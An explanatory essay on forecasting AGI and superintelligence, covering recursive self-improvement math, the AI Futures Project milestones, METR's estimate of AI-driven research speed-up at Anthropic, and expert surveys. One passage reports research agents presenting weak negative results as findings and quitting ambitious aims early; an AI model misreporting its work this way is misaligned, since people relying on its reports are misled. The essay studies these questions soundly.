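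This is a gain in breadth, because the same model also writes software and research reports. But it is still far from physical work like plumbing, because a simulator leaves out much of what makes such work difficult, including worn parts, slippery surfaces and the consequences of breaking something. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, describes an Anthropic video in which Fable 5.2 controls physical robots that solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. Anthropic chose what to include in the video, so the clips show that the model can do these things at least once, but not how often it fails.

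### Why a chart can be harder than a theorem

It seems odd that AI can help settle the most famous problem in mathematics and still not draw an acceptable chart. Part of the explanation is that a computer can check a proof. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving some step on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which is over 99% for 500 attempts. Lean throws out the failures, so only the successful attempt matters. Without a checker, somebody would have to read all 500 or pick one at random and be wrong 99 times in 100. Epoch's models had one attempt and no checker, and their preference for their own work suggests that they would make poor judges of repeated attempts.

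Automatic checking also helps developers train models on mathematics, but nobody has a program that can mark a research plan as good or bad in the same way.

Mathematical problems also come with a clear goal. The Riemann hypothesis has meant the same thing since 1859, and Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already contained a precise statement of it. By contrast, a request to "make a good chart of this" leaves the designer to decide what the reader needs to know. Epoch found that models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Users report something similar. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted.

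Some standards are also unstated, as in the car wash problem. Everybody knows that a car wash needs a car, but only Epoch's staff know exactly what Epoch considers too cluttered. New employees learn this from corrections. Some of what looks like poor judgement may therefore be a lack of information or memory. Epoch could test this by giving the models its grading criteria in advance. If their work became acceptable, that would show they had the skill but hadn't known the standards.

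That can't be the full explanation, though, because any careful researcher would know, even without reading Epoch's criteria, that a run cut off before it produced an answer shows little about a model's ability. Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its launch, writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the talent needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. The Epoch results are consistent with that, but Fable's rise from 65% to 82% in about a month suggests that the limit, if there is one, isn't fixed.

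### How much people did

An AI system's success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many attempts failed. OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once in October. If it had tried 1,000 problems, the success rate would be about 71%, but if it had tried 100,000, the rate would be under 1%. The theorems would be true either way, but an employer needs specific tasks done and can't keep only the ones the system happens to complete.

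An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. Over eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. Mollick told the same model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that uses the public agendas of 201 local governments to tell equipment salespeople about planned parks and water projects. Both demonstrations are impressive, but the prototype may be far from something people could rely on, and only customers can show whether the business will earn that much.

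Outsiders also can't easily separate a person's contribution from the model's. Most of what is known about who did what on the Riemann proof comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude and announced the proof in the week the company listed on the stock market. His account credits Claude generously and may be entirely accurate. But it doesn't show whether a less able mathematician could have guided the model to a proof, or whether Claude would have found one alone with more time.

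An experiment can separate a person's contribution from a model's better than a success story can. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model, and randomly assigned them to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight. With enough participants, this design would measure how much a better model adds to a person's work. To measure what the person adds to the model's work, researchers would have to give the same task to people alone, to the model alone, and to both together.

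## From general intelligence to superintelligence

Good argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. It could therefore build a better machine than people could, that machine could build one better still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

This shows that the machine would be a better designer than any person, but not that it could design something better than itself, or that each redesign would bring as large a gain as the last. Suppose the first redesign brings a 10% improvement, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving but never become more than about 21% better than the original. An intelligence explosion requires gains that stay the same size or grow from round to round, and Good had no data on whether they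 would.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than other animals.

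Once AGI existed, it would be fairly easy to run it faster and in more copies, because software is easy to copy and companies can buy more chips. At a hundred times human speed, a machine would do a year's thinking in under four days, but it would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish. A thousand copies of one model would also share its blind spots, so they may all make the same mistake.

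Better quality needs a better design, which takes research. Most people who now expect superintelligence soon therefore expect it to come from AI that does the research needed to produce better AI, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the full version, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help, had not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

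The case for expecting AI to automate AI research depends on what researchers do. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes their work as finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces, most of which comes down to software engineering. Models are already good at software engineering. The essay leaves open whether automation would only speed up the same sort of progress or would change what AI is.

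### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, divides the path to superintelligence into milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines the first and third milestones below, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the superhuman AI researcher.

| Milestone | Definition |
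|---|---|
| Automated Coder | a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher | a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | further ahead of the best people than they are of the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

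The first two are choices a real company could face, so they are easier to picture than most definitions of AGI. The last is less exact than it sounds, because nobody has a scale for measuring either gap.

The group's computer model links the milestones through a loop:

1. People and AIs write code. Together with the computing power set aside for experiments, this determines how many experiments a company can run.
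2. "Research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments, determines how much the company learns from them.
3. The lessons improve the company's software, so that it gets more ability out of the same amount of computing power.
4. The company trains a stronger model, which writes better code and has better taste.

An Automated Coder takes over the coding in step 1, and a superhuman AI researcher also takes over step 2. Under the model's assumptions, taste improves with general ability, so once AI has good taste, each round also leads to better-chosen experiments in the next.

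One of the group's simpler calculations depends heavily on a few guesses. In summer 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, and that it would make coding about 20 times as fast when it reached the level of an Automated Coder. He assumed that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. That number would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take 15 months.

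### When progress feeds on itself

Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends mostly on what economists call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency here means how much a company gets from a given amount of computing power, so doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

Let S be efficiency and R the total research effort so far, so that S grows in proportion to Rʳ. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to S:

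dR/dt = c × Rʳ

where c is a constant. Each doubling of R then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. With r above 1, that factor is below 1 and progress accelerates without any new hardware. The table assumes that the first doubling of R takes a year.

| r | Each doubling of effort takes | Time for ten doublings | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer than the last | 30 years | 128 times |
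| 1.0 | the same time | 10 years | 1,024 times |
| 1.2 | 13% less | 5.8 years | 4,096 times |
| 2.0 | half the time | 2 years | about a million times |

If r stayed at any value above 1, efficiency would become infinite in a finite time, but software can only get so efficient, and r has to fall as research approaches that limit. An r above 1 therefore means that progress would accelerate for a while, possibly long enough to matter a great deal.

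Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier put r at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. The published data are too poor to justify confidence that r is above or below 1. Nobody kept careful records of the effort that went into each improvement, and the past gains came from human researchers who were also getting more chips every year.

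### The parts that don't speed up

The equation assumes that AI does all the research. Until then, the work that people still do sets the pace. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose 60% of research work becomes ten times faster. That part now takes 6% of the original total time, and the other 40% takes as long as before. The research therefore takes 46% of the original time, making it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the accelerated part took no time, the research would be only 2.5 times as fast. To go ten times faster overall, a company would have to automate at least 90% of the work.

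This is slightly too pessimistic, because researchers change their mix of work when code takes almost no effort to write, and try things that used to require too much of it. But it explains why a huge speed-up in one person's work can go with a modest one for the company. It also helps explain why Lifland and colleagues insist that making overall progress 1.7 times faster is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times more productive.

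AI's abilities in research are as uneven as they are elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. They did worse on longer tasks, but improved between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI says that people are still central to the work.

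### Agents with a research question of their own

Giving an agent a whole research problem provides better evidence on the later milestones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

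Kirgis and colleagues avoided ordinary anonymous review because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances, and because the reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

The two agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. They tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They had AI reviewers check drafts dozens of times. None of these reviews recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

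A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, showed nearly all the same faults. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on questions that the agents had for six days, so the result doesn't show how a person would do in a week. The agents stopped too early even though neither money nor programming held them back, much like the agents that looked for causes in crystals and greenhouses.

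Agents do far better on tasks where a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases, including one where agents beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. So the step from Automated Coder to superhuman AI researcher may be much bigger than it appears from the coding results.

### An estimate from inside Anthropic

AI can speed up research long before it can run a project alone. METR staff spent mid-August to late October 2026 at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic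 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

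METR guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. Lifland and colleagues use METR's figures to calculate a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, which is close to 2 raised to the power 0.8.

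Employees using Anthropic's best internal model gave a much bigger number, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both numbers could be right. If progress is proportional to the speed of research, doing about 45% of the work 12 times as fast makes the whole 1.7 times as fast. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) recounts a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers thought AI was making them faster when it was making their tasks take 19% longer. Today's tools are far better, but there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at estimating their effect. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the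 company's own *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence would show competitors how to go faster. That may well be true, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

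The report is also weaker evidence for an explosion than for a speed-up. A company that doubles its pace once and then holds it steady reaches the same results sooner, but an explosion requires the pace to keep rising. Lifland and colleagues think it is, and one version of their forecast assumes that AI's contribution rose from 1.2 times in May to 1.7 times in November, but those are only two estimates, and both are uncertain. The report doesn't measure r either, because Anthropic's stock of chips was growing throughout and a benchmark index doesn't measure software efficiency.

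The AI Futures Project's own model did not predict this. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. An error that large is a good reason to bring the date forward, but it also makes the model's predictions about later developments less trustworthy.

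### Chips, experiments and harder problems

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, and a million of them sharing today's chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. This could stop the loop even if r is above 1. If doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises useful research effort by only 41% (a factor of √2), the exponent in the equation is halved, so an r of 1.4 acts like 0.7 and progress slows down.

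This argument has decent replies. Companies keep adding chips. More efficient software lets many experiments run on less compute, and a researcher who chooses experiments better needs fewer of them. METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic. However, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement, so readers can't tell how hard METR looked or what it found.

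Training time is a separate limit on the pace of progress. A better training method helps the next round of research only after somebody has trained a model with it. If that takes three months, the benefit is delayed by three months, however quickly new ideas arrive. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in 2026, and very fast takeoffs became less likely in its results.

The value of r already includes diminishing returns, which people often raise as a separate objection, arguing that researchers find the easy ideas first. An r of 1.2 means that good ideas are getting harder to find, but the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for it. The dispute is over how high r is and how soon it falls.

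A more serious difficulty, at least for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, is that AI research happens mostly on computers and much other work doesn't. A better AI scientist may produce a thousand plausible drug candidates in a day, but somebody still has to test them on cells, then animals, then patients. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science. Simulation will ease that bottleneck somewhat. But an explosion in software could leave AI far ahead of people in mathematics and programming while medicine improved only as fast as clinical trials allowed.

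### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that neither AI-driven improvement nor superintelligence requires a single machine that improves itself. He expected companies to automate AI research piece by piece, using many systems that each do a bounded job, such as preparing data, proposing a network design or testing the result. Together, these systems could produce new ones for other jobs as people asked for them. Eventually, there would be a superhuman service for practically everything, including developing new services, without any one agent that did everything or had long-term goals of its own.

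This doesn't fit the three stages well, because the collection as a whole would pass Bostrom's test for superintelligence, yet each part of it could be narrow. The world would then go from narrow AI to superintelligence without building a single machine with general intelligence.

The usual reply is that bounded services leave too much work for people, who have to divide a vague problem into jobs, pass what one service learned to the next, and notice when the plan no longer makes sense. Companies will pay for an agent that does this work, and that agent will look rather like a general intelligence.

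The evidence for Drexler's view is mixed. He was wrong if he expected specialized systems to do most of the work, because developers found it easier to train one broad model than thousands of narrow ones. Fable 5.2 even beat most systems built specifically to control robots. But companies often run many copies of a model, each with a limited job, connected by ordinary software and checked by tools such as Lean. A broad model can do a bounded task and then stop. His claim that superhuman performance doesn't require an agent with its own goals has not been refuted, though companies may still choose to build such agents.

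### Whether AGI has to come first

In the AI Futures Project's sequence of milestones, a superhuman AI researcher comes before AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. The takeoff therefore begins with a system that is superhuman at AI research but may be mediocre at law or graphic design. The takeoff doesn't require AGI. If anything, the system later produces AGI, which may by then be close to superintelligence.

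Good's argument allows this because the only activity that matters in it is designing machines. Conversely, a system could be AGI by the looser definitions and still be a poor AI researcher, as most people are, in which case its arrival would not set off an intelligence explosion.

How far the order can be reversed depends on how narrow AI research is. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed because they misjudged when a problem was solved, kept pursuing dead ends and lost track of their instructions, not because they lacked technical knowledge. These are general faults, and Epoch found similar ones when it gave models its employees' work. If a superhuman researcher has to be free of them, whatever fixes them will probably help with many other jobs, and the two milestones will arrive close together.

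The results in mathematics make it harder to dismiss another possibility, that a system able to try enough ideas in AI research may not need good judgement about any one of them. Benchmark scores can check those ideas somewhat as a proof checker checks proofs. Such a system would keep getting better at whatever a computer can score, and its successors would inherit that bias. They would have superhuman skill at proofs and code but make less progress at anything where success is a matter of opinion. The gap between their strengths and weaknesses would widen with each generation, and they would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence until the weaknesses had improved as well.

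## What surveys and forecasts say about the dates

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027. Two months earlier, the research group AI Impacts had published a survey in which the median date for machines that beat people at every task was 2042. The dates are for different milestones, and the survey's respondents had answered almost two years before.

### Every task and every occupation

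AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016, and it asks about human-level AI in two ways. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The other is about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. These are the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance of each:

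| Asked in | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The dates for occupations, on the right, should be no later than the dates for tasks, on the left, but they are at least 56 years later. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but AI Impacts' definition requires only that someone could build them. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of nurses and judges when asked about occupations, and of work on a screen when asked about tasks. The gap suggests that many researchers don't have a settled date in mind.

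The dates also depend on the form of the question. Some respondents are asked for the year by which an event has a given probability, and others for the probability that it happens by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences can shift the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The published median may not be the answer any one respondent would give.

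The change in forecasts over time is more informative than the dates themselves, because the questions have stayed much the same. In 2016 the median forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061, or 45 years away. By the end of 2024 it was 18 years away.

For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts gets its names. The answers also date from the month OpenAI released o1, and models have improved a great deal since then.

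### Newer polls

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) cites this result as a reason to doubt that AGI is close. But the question was about a method and didn't mention a date, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new idea to produce AGI within five years. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach in early 2025, when models that reason at length before answering were only a few months old.

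*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a panel that regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) about AI. Its April and May 2026 survey asked for the date of AGI, defined as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Jason Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the prediction 'AGI 2027' be graded?") that the median answer was 2050.

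The newest poll found very different views. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and another 19.4% within three to five. In total, about two thirds thought such a system already existed or would exist by 2031. With so few respondents, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about eight points, even if the sample was random.

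The easier definition probably explains a good part of the difference from LEAP, since a system could perform well on a wide range of tasks long before it beat top experts at nearly all of them. The two groups may also hold different views. Nobody has asked the same people about both definitions to find out how much each reason contributes.

### What Metaculus counts as AGI

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can enter a prediction and change it later, and each question has rules for what would count. The question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a type of Turing test, get 90% on Winograd schemas, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The stricter AGI question requires passing a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners, high scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and the ability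 to assemble a model car from written instructions.

These rules are clearer than most definitions of AGI, but they were based on the tests in use at the time, and the Winograd requirement is long out of date. The model car requirement could keep the stricter question open after AI had taken over most office work, so that question's forecast date is partly a forecast about robots.

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 their median forecast was about 50 years away. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9%. These figures all predate METR's November report on Anthropic, so they may be well out of date.

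### Extending a line

Forecasters can also extend a trend instead of asking people for a date. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1 times annually. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $20 billion × 4.1⁶, or about $95 trillion, which is most of what the world economy produces in a year today. The trend alone is no reason to expect customers to keep spending four times as much every year, and nobody knows how much revenue would show that a company had AGI.

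The best-known forecast of the early 2020s extended computing power instead. In her 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the capacity of the human brain, and how fast the amount available was growing. The waiting time is then

years = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth factor)

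Suppose AGI needs a million times more computing power than is available now. If the supply doubles every year, the wait is 20 years. If it triples, the wait is under 13 years, and if it grows tenfold, six. The date is less sensitive to errors in the estimated requirement than to errors in the growth rate. If AGI needs ten million times more computing power instead, and the supply triples every year, it arrives only about two years later.

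Cotra's central dates were in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of her assumptions held up but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. She was right that computing power would drive progress, which most of her critics had doubted.

Forecasters now often extrapolate from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's tasks are much tidier than real ones and that companies' own records show far shorter horizons. OpenAI's October figures support him, since its agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

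That alone would not delay the forecasts by much. If the true horizon is two hours instead of METR's 16, it has to double three more times, which takes a year at four months per doubling. Naam's stronger argument is that, at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If the horizon doubles every year instead of every four months, every forecast date would be much later. Four months of one company's data can't establish the doubling time, but growth in the real-world horizon is the right thing to measure.

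### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, became known for a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the post reads like a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. So people paid attention in April 2025 when his group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027.

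The title of AI 2027 gave the most likely year, not the median. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, which would make 2027 the best single guess but still 85% likely to be wrong. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later.

The dates then moved back. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, had put AI that beats top experts at virtually everything in 2031. By November 2025 he had moved it to 2035. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, declared that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo now doubted it would come this decade. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported in January that the group expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Since then the dates have moved forward again:

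| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| around January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| before November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Much of the April change came from data, but some came from judgement. New models had longer time horizons than expected, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. He had also assumed that an Automated Coder would have to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. The AI Futures Project says he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that decision alone brings the date forward by about six months. AI 2027's *Takeoff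 Forecast* acknowledges that there isn't enough evidence to do without intuitive judgement.

In November Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, gave February 2027. They also estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. These estimates all assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

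Most of the methods rely on information from Anthropic, such as METR's estimate, the staff's reports of their own productivity and the company's chart of how much research it has automated, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff are too enthusiastic, several of the methods will be wrong together.

The group's grades for its own scenario also changed quickly. Earlier in 2026 it judged that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, pointed out that this figure came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, and that the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues put that speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Either the speed-up grew sharply within a few months or at least one of the estimates was badly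 wrong.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. These forecasters read each other's work, and many of them had just read the same METR report, so their updates don't independently confirm its findings. Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world whose premises remain hotly contested.

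### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have greatly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own for the LEAP panel.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
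| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd thinks AI company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

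Mathematics was the biggest surprise. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. By December 2024 the median had moved slightly later, to about 2054. By Todd's count AI solved its first such problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A strict judge might wait for a proof that AI finds without a mathematician's help, but the researchers were still off by decades.

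Respondents to the same survey predicted that machines would solve a Millennium problem 12 years after they could do every task better than people. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since people haven't solved most of these problems either, but the gap is another sign that respondents answer each question separately.

Predictions about work have a worse record, and they have tended to be too early rather than too late. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five prominent predictions as settled by September, four of them wrong. In those four, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would soon be obsolete, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The correct prediction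 was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Five cases are very few, and the site picks the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest. Todd scored mostly benchmarks and revenue. Still, the two records are consistent. People underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks with a clear score and overestimated how soon it would replace workers. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Forecasting AGI requires getting both the technical progress and the effect on jobs right, so a good record on FrontierMath is only a modest reason to trust someone's date for the automation of office work.

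Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses, since nobody can yet check whether events that a group calls 50% likely happen about half the time.

### Where the definition isn't the problem

Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions cause only some of the disagreement over dates. Comparing LEAP with the AI Futures Project supports this. The AI Futures Project's equivalent of AGI has to match top experts at virtually everything, not just at 90% of non-physical work, so it should come later than LEAP's. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's median is 2050.

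Some of the gap arises because LEAP's definition limits the cost, its panel answered six months before METR's report, and the AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown. But these differences can hardly account for a gap of more than twenty years. Even before the report, Kokotajlo expected a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. The two groups also expect different things to happen. They probably disagree about whether progress on well-defined tasks will carry over to messy ones, and whether AI that improves AI research will keep speeding up that research.

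The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, made nine predictions in October 2026, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year and counts one as right only if it meets all its conditions. Of his previous ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But as Jason Lee points out, "AGI 2027" comes with no definition, so there are no conditions to check.

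The AI Futures Project's prediction has a definition, but outsiders may struggle to check whether it has come true because the definition depends on what an AI company would prefer. The company would know first and might have good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

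## Public claims that AGI has arrived or is near

AI companies sometimes have reasons to announce AGI as well as to keep quiet about it. Long before the term existed, people in the field were promising AGI within a few years.

### Simon and Minsky

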